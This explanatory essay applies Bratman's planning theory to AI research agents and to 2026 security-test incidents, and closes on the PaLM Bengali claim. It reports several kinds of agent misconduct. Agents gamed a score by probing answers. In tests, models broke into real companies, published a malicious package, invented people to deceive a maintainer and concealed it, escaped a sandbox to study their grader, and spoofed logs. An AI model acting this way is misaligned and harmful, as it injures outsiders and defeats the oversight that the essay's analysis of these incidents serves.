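AI researchers once treated planning mainly as a search for a sequence of actions leading from a known starting point to a goal. Early tests of planning in language models set puzzles of this kind, such as listing the moves that rearrange a stack of blocks. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) had already pointed out that designers of planning programs typically assumed the world would stay the same while the programs worked. A real agent has limited time to think, and things change in the meantime. The paper therefore outlined an artificial agent based on a theory about people that the philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) had developed.

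The theory distinguishes the recipes that an agent knows from the plans that it has adopted. Someone may know three ways to get to the airport without planning to go there. Adopting a plan is a commitment that affects later thinking. A woman who plans to attend a meeting has to work out how to get there. She doesn't consider options that would make her miss it, and she can arrange the rest of her day assuming she will be there.

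Plans are usually partial. A person may plan to buy a book on the way home without having decided how to pay for it. But she has to fill in the missing steps in time, and her plans have to be consistent with each other. If she plans to spend all her cash at lunch, she can't also plan to pay for the book in cash.

Plans also have to be fairly stable. Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives the example of someone who has decided to go to the theatre and learns on the way that there is also a string quartet concert. He might choose the concert if he reconsidered, but reconsidering takes time and may upset his other arrangements, so it can be reasonable to keep to the plan. But if he comes to believe that he can't get into the theatre, he has to reconsider.

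People rarely deliberate about whether to reconsider a plan, so they rely on habits that prompt them to do so when it is likely to be worthwhile. Bratman and colleagues proposed a mechanism for their artificial agent that suspends a plan under certain conditions. If the mechanism is too sensitive, the agent keeps rethinking everything and its plans are useless, but if it is not sensitive enough, the agent carries on when it should stop. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) later set out formal conditions under which an agent can drop a goal.

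This account defines a plan largely by its effects on later choices, so researchers can look for those effects in an agent's behaviour. They can check whether the agent keeps to its instructions and its own schedule or lets them lapse for no reason, whether its use of time and money matches what the task needs, and whether it drops an approach when the evidence shows it has failed. Someone who agrees with Searle that programs never literally intend anything will not accept that an agent which passes these checks has intentions. But the checks would still distinguish an agent that acts on its written plan from one that writes a plan and doesn't act on it.

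### Two research questions, six days each

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a task long enough for these checks to apply. They took the main questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. An agent had to write a paper answering each question, and the original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, graded its work. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

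One question was whether developers can split a model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the weights. The other was how to build an alarm that detects when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed. The alarm had to work without access to the right answers.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, separate credits for the chips its experiments needed, and full web access. It could check its remaining time and money at any moment, keep a research log, and pass work to subagents, which were other copies of the model. One subagent reviewed drafts as a conference referee would.

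The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the five-day deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

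The research was much worse. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the paper on personality scored 2 and the paper on tables scored 1. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on tables, said the agent had made "a huge leap" by trying a few signals from inside the model that didn't work and concluding that no such signal could. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personality, thought the choice of traits was arbitrary and one of the main measures might be circular, because the agent had trained a model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting words typical of it.

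Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures:

- poor judgement about what makes research good enough to publish;
- uncreative responses to problems in the design of the research;
- failure to go back and start again from a dead end;
- poor awareness of time and money;
- instruction drift, in which an agent gradually stops following its instructions.

### How the agents did on Bratman's checks

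The agents followed their instructions less and less as the days passed, which Kirgis and colleagues attribute partly to compaction. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the limit of nine, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review. Each agent had credit for one report from the best outside reviewing tool, but only one agent used it.

The agents also abandoned their own schedules. The agent working on personality planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours. After five hours it had some basic positive results from one method, and it never returned to the other two. Those results were a reason to pursue that method, but not to skip the comparison. People also sometimes let a plan lapse without reconsidering it. *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* (Makowski, 2016) argues that Bratman's theory needs an additional norm mainly for such cases.

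Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models have a poor sense of how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who cannot revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon.

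The agents dropped individual ideas too quickly but were too slow to change their overall approach. The agent working on tables rejected all six ideas it considered within fourteen hours, based on small or artificial tests. It then argued that the alarm was impossible and spent the remaining days supporting that conclusion. The task may have encouraged this, because the agent had to produce a paper and could not report that it had failed. But it had time to try something new, and it could have had a subagent start afresh.

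The agents' own reviewers accepted none of the drafts in fifteen rounds of revision. The reviewers found many of the faults that human experts later identified, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. In Bratman's terms, they reconsidered a sentence or an experiment after an unfavorable review, but did not reconsider the project.

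Even so, these agents chose experiments to test the hypotheses they had listed, and when a machine crashed, they repaired it and continued with the experiment. An agent can make a plan and fail to follow it, so the failures are better evidence of bad planning than of no planning. Researchers could get stronger evidence about whether the written plans caused the later choices by changing the plans, much as they have intervened on internal activity. They could edit a step in the plan file halfway through a run, without telling the agent, and see whether it follows the new version.

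### How much two papers can show

OpenClaw may have been to blame. The bug in it forced the session to restart fourteen times in one run and five times in the other, and the agent lost some of its context each time. Kirgis and colleagues therefore gave the question about tables to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex, OpenAI's harness for its own models.

This agent also failed to make a new contribution, but it mismanaged its budget in the opposite way. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing. It did better than the first agent at finding and using data that had changed in the real world. The first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failures, although it covered only one of the questions and the researchers spent less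 time adapting the harness.

The other limitations are harder to remove. There were only two papers, and they may not represent other kinds of AI research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had answered the same questions in their own way. In a side comment on his review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which only a reviewer who had written the original could have said. His other objections do not depend on that comparison, and the agents' AI reviewers raised several of them too.

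The study's core team is known for doubting that recursive self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary of the study, its leaders, Kapoor and Narayanan, call the findings tentative and acknowledge that their views could have influenced the work. The team recruited collaborators who disagreed with them and released reviews, code and logs for others to check. The collaborators still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or became locked into their early conclusions.

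### What a fixed score changes

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which agents did far better than researchers on a problem in AI safety. The problem is how a weak model can train a stronger one, and it stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success with a single number:

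performance gap recovered = (result − weak model's result) ÷ (best possible result − weak model's result)

The best possible result is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of a test right and the best possible result is 80%. A method that brings the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap, or 0.5.

Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods on the task of judging which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days and cost about $18,000. With the illustrative figures above, the researchers would have raised the strong model's result to about 65%, and the agents would have raised it to about 79%.

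The comparison favours the agents in some ways. They worked for 800 hours in total, while the two researchers could not have worked more than 336 hours in a week even without sleeping. The agents could also invent new methods, while the researchers adjusted known ones. The experiment does not show what experienced researchers could have achieved with the same time and freedom.

People also made some of the most important decisions. They chose the problem and how to score it, and they gave each agent a different general direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had.

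A fixed score makes it much easier to decide when to drop an approach. The agents with a fixed score could submit their answers after each attempt and learn whether the score had gone up. An agent in a shadow evaluation had to judge whether a disappointing result meant that the idea was wrong, the test was too small or the question needed a different approach. Its reviewers said that the paper was not good enough, but not which other approach would work better.

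A score also makes it more useful for an agent to try many ideas, even if many are bad, because it can recognise the good ones by testing them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that the number of ideas might compensate for a lack of "research taste", an intuitive sense of which ideas will work. It also warns that the problem was unusually well suited to automation because it had one objective measure of success.

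Some agents exploited that measure. On a set of mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak model. Others found the correct answers by changing one answer at a time in their submissions and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries, but none of the researchers had predicted these tricks. In the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, and the agents usually gave up attractive claims when the results did not support them.

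Some of the methods worked on new tasks. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Another worked in mathematics but made coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the more successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it brought no statistically significant improvement. Wen and colleagues think they may have applied it badly, but they also say the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they started with.

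The experiment also provides some evidence about how these agents plan. In development runs, Wen and colleagues made the agents follow a fixed sequence: propose an idea, write a plan, write the code, run a small test, then train in full. The agents did worse this way than with no set procedure. Without one, they first ran a small experiment to test an uncertain assumption, and trained in full only if the assumption held. This is what Bratman would expect of a good planner, who leaves details open until there is enough information to settle them. But Wen and colleagues did not test this at full scale.

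In August, Anthropic reported a follow-up in which agents looked for training methods to reduce failures such as deception. The best method still worked on a model 4.5 times as large and did better than ideas from experienced researchers. This weakens the objection that agents find only tricks that work on one small model, but the agents were again working towards measurable results.

### Tests of newer models

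The shadow evaluations may already be out of date, because Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Even at the time, Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research. They plan to repeat the exercise with more papers and newer models.

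*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how much models have improved at choosing and interpreting experiments. A model proposes experiments on one of eight fixed problems, and a separate agent writes and runs the code. The model's multiplier is the computing time the best human expert on that problem needs to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the model needs. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2.

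Claude Opus 4.8, the model in the main shadow evaluations, had a multiplier of 0.84. Opus 5.5's was 2.3, with a wide 95% interval (1.15–4.37). Newer models also seem to make better use of a long run. In 43% of its runs, Claude Fable 5.1 was still improving its answer after 30 of the 40 hours of computing time, compared with 21% for the older GPT-5. So the finding that agents stop working too early may no longer hold, at least for problems with a clear score.

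Jaffe and Sherburn also tried hiding the score on four of the problems. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, neither fall was statistically significant. The human experts had been able to see the score, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with people under equal conditions. But the results are consistent with the contrast between Anthropic's experiment and the shadow evaluations.

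Newer models still had some weaknesses. The strongest human experts began by repeating the same experiment to measure how much its result varied, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to combine several training runs in one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway through, except when the code failed. Jaffe and Sherburn found no components new to the literature in the 540 model submissions they classified, but they found none in the human submissions either.

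More thinking between experiments may help. In one version of the test, Opus 5.0 had to keep generating text until it had produced 200,000 tokens or its current experiment had finished. Under this requirement, it often wrote down what result it expected and what would make it stop an experiment early. Bratman and colleagues' artificial agent needed similar conditions for suspending a plan. The requirement raised the model's multiplier by a factor of 1.38, but the interval (0.86–2.18) includes 1, which would mean no improvement.

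Unlike TasteVal, where people choose the problem, *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) let the agents choose what to investigate. Kanke gave seven recent papers on language technology to six models, including GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Working alone or as a team of copies, each model proposed five small experiments per paper, predicted whether each experiment would reach a threshold the model had set, and ranked them by how worthwhile they were. A separate agent then tried to run all the experiments, and three AI models judged the results.

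Of the 415 experiments, the judges rated 194 as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed most of these 73.

The agents were less successful at ranking their own ideas. Their top-ranked experiment was the one the judges valued most in 38% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from a random pick. But choosing the experiment the agent had written down first did about as well (a difference of 3 percentage points, 95% interval −8 to 15). The top-ranked experiment was also the first one written down in 47% of cases, so the agents may partly have ranked their ideas in the order they thought of them.

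*rTaste* has no human comparison, and two of its three judges were also among the models it tested. The agents knew that all their experiments would run, so they had little reason to rank them carefully. Kanke proposes a better test of planning, in which an agent would get a fixed budget to divide among its own experiments and could change the division after seeing the first results. Human researchers would get the same budget, which would show whether they divide it better.

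## Agents that attacked real systems during tests: what did they believe and intend?

In 2026, agents in several security tests kept pursuing their task after it had led them into real computer systems, whereas the research agents in the shadow evaluations tended to drop ideas too soon. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have disclosed unwanted behaviour by agents, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

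### The incidents

The best documented cases are four that Anthropic assessed in September. In each, a Claude model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional organisation's machine, an exercise called capture the flag. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. As is usual in such tests, the safeguards that block hacking were off.

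| Model | What it did | What it wrote about its target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Part of a simulated internet |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped | Part of a replica of the internet, and later a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took and deleted data at a company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's | A real company that was part of the exercise |
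| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside organisation's machine after failing to abandon the task | Machines belonging to the exercise |

A separate incident happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

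### Did Mythos 5 believe it was in a simulation?

Anthropic wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic thought it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Mythos 5 described the results of 72% of its actions as simulated, and clearly identified a sign of the real internet only three times. But when the researchers showed each result separately to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems.

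This shows that the model could recognise the signs. It is weaker evidence of bias, because the copies saw the results without the earlier context, including the instruction that there was no internet access. That instruction was a good reason to doubt that the internet was real. A model that starts out 99% sure it is in a simulation, then sees something five times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, should still be about 95% sure. After three independent signs of that strength it should be 44% sure, and after five, 3%. Mythos 5 saw far more than five signs, although they were not fully independent, since a very good replica would produce them all.

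Other tests give better evidence of bias, because they found changes in the model's answers that did not reflect new evidence about where it was. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did, although it had seen more signs of the real internet. The figure rose again to about 40% after the harness replaced older text with a summary for the second time. The model was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm (27% against 13%) when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read.

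Under Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, a belief should also affect what the model does. To test this, the researchers replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time, as before. The model dropped its original route to publishing the package only when a line of output stated outright that the machine was on the live internet. Even then, in 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

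The model's statement that it was in a simulation had some bearing on what it did, because its behaviour changed when the statement was flatly contradicted. But how likely it said a simulation was usually had little influence on whether it went ahead. People sometimes hold similar beliefs about habits they don't want to give up.

### Did the models know that their targets were real?

Opus 4.7 fairly clearly believed the company was real. It wrote about real users, and when the researchers asked if the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it had permission to be there, apparently because it could reach the company's website from the exercise and the names matched.

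The replays support this interpretation. The model acted against the company's system in about 69% of replays of the original situation. Adding a record showing that the company was years old barely changed the rate (67%), as one would expect if the model already took the company to be real. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model read from the system without changing anything. A firmer note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

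It is harder to show that Opus 4.7 knew it had no permission. It had almost never raised the matter unprompted. When the researchers asked who exactly had given permission, it conceded every time that nobody had, but the question was pointed, and models tend to give way when users challenge them.

The strongest claim about what a model knew is in the headline of Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), which states that Mythos 5 carried on in the AISI case although it knew it was doing harm. This goes somewhat beyond the experimental evidence. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the incident in a simulation and found that the model frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, it said that attacking would harm real people.

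According to The Indian Express, the researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would be harmful. The answer and the attack therefore came from different runs with the same starting point. When asked, the model could work out that the attack was harmful, but this does not show that it did so during the attack.

Anthropic also looked for knowledge inside Mythos 5, using a tool that describes a model's internal activity in English. In 234 actions, the model explicitly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. For 44 of these, the tool's description indicated that the surroundings were real. Such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence that the model had unspoken doubts. A much better test would be to change that internal state and see whether the model then stopped, but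 nobody has reported doing this.

### Did they intend harm?

Philosophers distinguish what people intend from what they merely foresee. In a standard example that Bratman discussed, one bomber pilot kills civilians to frighten the enemy, and another destroys a weapons factory knowing that civilians nearby will die. Only the first pilot would have to follow the civilians if they moved away.

By this test, nothing in the published evidence suggests that any of the models aimed to cause harm. They were looking for the flag, and some would have been willing to give up the task. The version of Opus 4.6 tried to do so eight times, but the command did not work. In replays that gave the internal research model an approved way to end the task, the model always used it within four turns of finding that its original target was gone.

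Harm and deception can also be means to an end, and people intend the means they choose. In the AISI case, the model invented identities to make the maintainer trust the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. It adjusted its behaviour to keep the deception working, as the first pilot would adjust his course. According to AISI, nobody had instructed the model to deceive.

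This is good evidence that the model aimed to make the maintainer accept something false. Whether it aimed to deceive a real person depends on whether it believed the maintainer was one. Infobae reports that the model described the project's maintainers as part of the simulation while treating other users in the same conversation as real. A player who lies to a video game character does not intend to deceive anybody, but is at least reckless if they have good reason to suspect that the character is a real person.

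Publishing the package is also best described as reckless. In law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, while negligence means failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, and never tested this systematically. "Negligent" is too mild for what it did at that point, because the risk had already appeared in its reasoning. Opus 4.7 hardly ever considered whether it had permission, so "negligent" may suit it better.

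Anthropic found that Mythos 5's persistence varied with how recently it had been reminded to touch only the systems named in its task. When the reminder was the last thing the model had read, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. When three turns of its own activity followed the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. Anthropic calls this effect "momentum".

Infobae reports a similar pattern from Anthropic's later analysis of the AISI case. Adding a warning about real people to the model's notes before the attack cut the share of replays in which it attacked from 83% to 13%. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when it saw explicit evidence that the people were real. AISI found that such warnings made little difference, perhaps because its summaries described an attack already in progress. In Bratman's terms, the plan was too stable, since new information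 that should have made the model reconsider did not.

### "Escaped", "broke out" and "decided"

Journalists quickly described the Anthropic incidents as breakouts, which is misleading because a mistake had left the way to the internet open. Digital Trends' *Claude went rogue during a test and broke into three real companies* has Claude breaking out of sealed-off environments, and The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out* says the models "escaped". Both descriptions imply that the models worked to get past a barrier. "Broke into" is accurate, because the models did enter companies' systems without permission. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* more accurately says the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". At AISI there was nothing to escape from, because the institute had allowed internet access.

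In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown security flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates models, investigated. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 agents took part in the attack, and their apparent motive was to find out how the program that scored their test worked. The agents did escape in the ordinary sense of the word, but it doesn't follow that they wanted freedom. METR also classed 7% of the transcripts it examined as spoofed, so investigators cannot always trust an agent's log.

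Anthropic's models harmed outsiders because they persisted with their assignment. The phrase "went rogue" suggests nearly the opposite, that they abandoned the assignment for aims of their own.

It is harder to judge whether the models "decided" what to do. Within its first 70 actions, Mythos 5 settled on publishing the package, and it spent more than a thousand further actions on this, trying another way whenever one failed. That is much of what people mean by deciding on a plan. It is less clear that the internal research model decided to stop. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that this model, its newest, had stopped attacking when it recognised that its target was a real company. When Anthropic later replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases.

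If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each set of ten actions, it would stop within a hundred actions about 43% of the time. If the same thing kept it going each time, it might never stop. In either case, the single run that people read about was a poor guide to what the model was disposed to do.

### Are they agents in the philosophical sense?

So far "agent" has meant a model in a harness that observes, acts and checks results. Philosophers usually require more. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that companies and other groups can be agents. In their account, an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the ability to act on the former to bring about what the latter specify. They do not require consciousness, which a company presumably lacks.

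The models in these incidents meet much of this definition. They had a goal, gathered information about their surroundings and changed their methods when something failed. The experiment with Opus 4.7 is especially good evidence, because the model's behaviour changed when it was told something different about permission, but not when it was given a fact it already accepted. We would expect this from something that acts on its goals and its picture of the situation. The model can also be described as producing likely text, but that description wouldn't have helped anyone predict which of the two changes would work.

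One objection is that the goal belonged to whoever wrote the instructions. The model had nothing to gain or lose, and it stopped pursuing the flag when the run ended. An employee also takes on other people's goals, but she has her own reasons and can resign. A defender of the models' agency can answer that a person must have such stakes and reasons, but that an agent may be something much simpler.

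A more serious problem is that the models' attitudes were unstable. When asked for the probability that its target was real, Mythos 5 answered 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead despite that chance, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and reduced it to 1–2%. If what a model "believes" depends this much on who is asking and what it has just done, it may not act from any single point of view. On Shanahan's role-playing account, the model was continuing a story about a hacker in an exercise, and the story didn't include bystanders. That explains the instability well, and also explains why the model treated security scanners as scripted characters. But even if the model was playing a role, its actions had real effects, and it chose them over many hours based on what had worked.

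On balance, the evidence supports calling the models agents in List and Pettit's undemanding sense, with beliefs that are patchier than a person's. There is little evidence that they had anything richer, such as values they would defend when the task changed.

### Who is answerable?

If the models are only tools, responsibility lies with the people who built, tested and ran them. Those people made several mistakes. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the test environment, noticed the open connection, and nobody was watching the runs as they happened. AISI acknowledges that it was too slow to reconsider unrestricted internet access as models improved. In some of its runs, a faulty prompt also implied that the task could not be solved legitimately.

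Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on tasks that were impossible to complete properly and that rewarded it for accepting failure. The company released the other version, which its employees found much more usable. Anthropic now thinks that leaving those tasks out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

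Calling the models agents does not remove any of this responsibility. A dog is an agent on most accounts, but its owner is still responsible if it bites someone. List and Pettit add that an agent is itself responsible only if it faces a choice that matters morally, can understand and judge the options, and has control over which it takes. Mythos 5 faced such a choice and could judge the options, at least when asked. Its control is doubtful, because a few turns of its own activity were enough to override a reminder.

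Being answerable also requires being able to give an honest account of what one did. Mythos 5's answers contradicted each other and changed with the supposed audience, so it could not do this reliably. Blaming it would achieve little beyond what retraining would. Even someone who regarded it as a full moral agent could still hold its makers responsible, as people do with an employer who sends out badly trained staff without supervision.

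The philosopher Andreas Matthias warned in 2004 of a "responsibility gap". When a machine learns its behaviour, its makers may be unable to predict or control what it does, so it may be unfair to blame them, but blaming the machine isn't appropriate either. This applies to a small extent here, because Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. But the company had seen milder forms of it, and checking whether a test computer can reach the internet does not require predicting what a model will do with the connection. In July, Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

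Describing a model's behavior in mental terms can shift blame toward the model or away from it. Saying that it "went rogue" blames the model, while saying that it "believed it was in a simulation" makes the incident sound like an honest mistake. In July, the second description supported the company's view that the incident was closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model.

### How journalists word it, and whether readers trust it more

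Words like these are less common in the news than the headlines about Claude might suggest. Jo Mackiewicz, Jeanine Aune and colleagues searched more than 20 billion words of English-language news for "AI" and "ChatGPT" followed by mental verbs such as "thinks", "knows" and "wants". The most common mental verb after "AI" was "needs", with 661 uses. After "ChatGPT" it was "knows", with only 32. Many of the uses did not make AI sound very human, either. "AI needs data" is similar to "the car needs petrol", whereas "AI needs to understand the real world" suggests something closer to a mind.

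Counting verbs misses articles that present a system as an actor in other ways. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* reports that 45.5% of news articles centred on language models presented the technology as agentic, but only 8.8% did so in explicitly mental terms. The latter make up 0.8% of all the articles about AI in the collection. So journalists seem to write much more often that a model does things than that it thinks or wants things.

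Critics worry that human-like descriptions lead people to trust AI too much. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested this on 954 people. They invented 16 products, such as a drone and a language tutor, and wrote two short descriptions of each, one with human-like wording and one without. The four kinds of human-like wording were verbs of thinking ("know"), verbs of independent action ("choose"), biological terms ("neurons") and verbs of communication ("tell"). Participants compared two products of the same type, one described in each way, and chose the one they would trust more for themselves or the one they thought would give better results.

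Overall, the wording made no significant difference. When choosing for themselves, participants picked the product with the human-like description 2,544 times (51%) and the other 2,441 times (49%). The split was almost the same when they judged which product would give better results. With nearly 5,000 choices, an overall effect of more than two or three percentage points is unlikely in this setting.

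There were some exceptions. Participants choosing for themselves preferred the human-like descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants. In the first round, 56.5% chose these descriptions, which used verbs of thinking. In the second round, the researchers described the same products with verbs of independent action, and 55% still chose the human-like versions. When the researchers used verbs of thinking for tutors and shopping apps instead, participants showed no such preference (49.8%). The type of product therefore seems to matter more than the type of wording. In the first round, participants also preferred the plain descriptions of drones. Age was the only personal characteristic associated with the choices, and people aged 61 to 65 had the clearest preference for human-like wording. Inie and colleagues made many comparisons, so some of these results may be due to chance.

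The experiment has limited relevance to the security incidents. Participants read short pitches for imaginary products and had to choose one of each pair, even if they trusted neither. Several said they chose based on what could go wrong. For example, one preferred AI that transports goods to AI that transports people. The researchers did not test whether people rely on a product more after using it, or whether readers blame a developer less when they read that "the model went rogue".

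The Associated Press, whose stylebook many English-language newsrooms follow, already advises journalists to avoid language that gives AI systems human characteristics, because the systems can seem to have thoughts or feelings but do not. It also advises them to check developers' claims about their own products. Some organisations go further. Inie and colleagues cite Emily Tucker of the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, who announced in 2022 that she would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". Inie and colleagues prefer the term "probabilistic automation".

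Neither policy settles what to write about Mythos 5. "Probabilistic automation published a malicious package" avoids words for mental states but leaves out that the system had considered whether publishing it would be wrong. A reporter can avoid most of the difficulty by describing what the model did and quoting or paraphrasing what it wrote. For example, the report could say that Mythos 5 published the package after writing that doing so on the real internet would not be okay, and that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

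## The claim that Google's AI taught itself Bengali

In April 2023, the American television programme *60 Minutes* said that some AI systems were teaching themselves skills that nobody expected them to have. Its example, in the CBS News transcript *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, was a Google program that "adapted, on its own" after someone prompted it in "the language of Bangladesh, which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, then said that with very little prompting in Bengali, the program could translate all of Bengali.

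The program was PaLM, the language model behind Google's chatbot Bard, and Google had trained it on Bengali.

### The correction

Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, pointed this out on Twitter. BuzzFeed News reported that she referred to a paper by Google researchers, which listed Bengali as 0.026% of PaLM's training data.

That is a small share of a very large total, 780 billion tokens. The Daily Beast put the Bengali part at roughly 194 million tokens, which fits the percentage. Even if each Bengali word took four tokens, PaLM had processed nearly 50 million words of Bengali, as many as in several hundred novels. Margaret Mitchell therefore saw no mystery. In her view, a model trained on Bengali will use what it has learned of the language when prompted in it, and no model can produce well-formed sentences in a language it has never had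 access to.

Emily Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, also objected to Manyika's statement. She asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how Google had tested it.

Google spokesperson Jason Post replied that the company had never claimed that PaLM's training left out Bengali. The false statement did come from the programme's narration, not from anyone at Google. Post maintained that the achievement was still impressive, because Google had trained PaLM only to complete sentences in many languages, not to translate or answer questions.

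### What was still surprising

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had made a stronger claim when he demonstrated PaLM in 2022. He said it had never seen parallel sentences, meaning the same sentence in Bengali and English.

*Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) gives a reason to doubt this. It found more than 30 million translation pairs between English and 44 other languages in PaLM's training data. The total does not show how many of the pairs were Bengali, but it is risky to assume there were none. Experiments on smaller models indicated that text of this kind partly explains how such models learn to translate.

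Predicting the next token can be practice in translation. If a web page gives a recipe in English and then in Bengali, the English version helps predict the next Bengali word. A model that learns to use it will make better predictions, even though nobody set translation as a task. So Post was right about the task Google had set for PaLM, but PaLM may have had a lot of training in translation.

When Google's researchers tested PaLM, they found that a general training procedure had produced a useful skill in Bengali, which made up about one in 4,000 of its training tokens. That is surprising, but less so than a model teaching itself a language. PaLM had probably learned much of what it needed for its answers, such as facts about the world, from text in other languages.

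Viewers of the same broadcast heard both that one of these systems had taught itself a language and that the systems only predict words. Manyika asked the presenter what follows "peanut butter and". The presenter answered "jelly", and Manyika explained that Bard was "just predicting the next word".

### One training step

Manyika's example can show what happens in training. Suppose that the training text continues with "jelly", but the model gives "jelly" a probability of only 0.2. It gives "bread" 0.5 and "honey" 0.3, with practically nothing left for other tokens. The network first computes a score for each token, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

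probability of a token = e^score ÷ sum of e^score for all tokens

The training software calculates an error signal for each score. The signal is the token's probability minus 1 for the token that actually came next, and just the probability for every other token. The signal for "jelly" is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and the minus sign means the score was too low.

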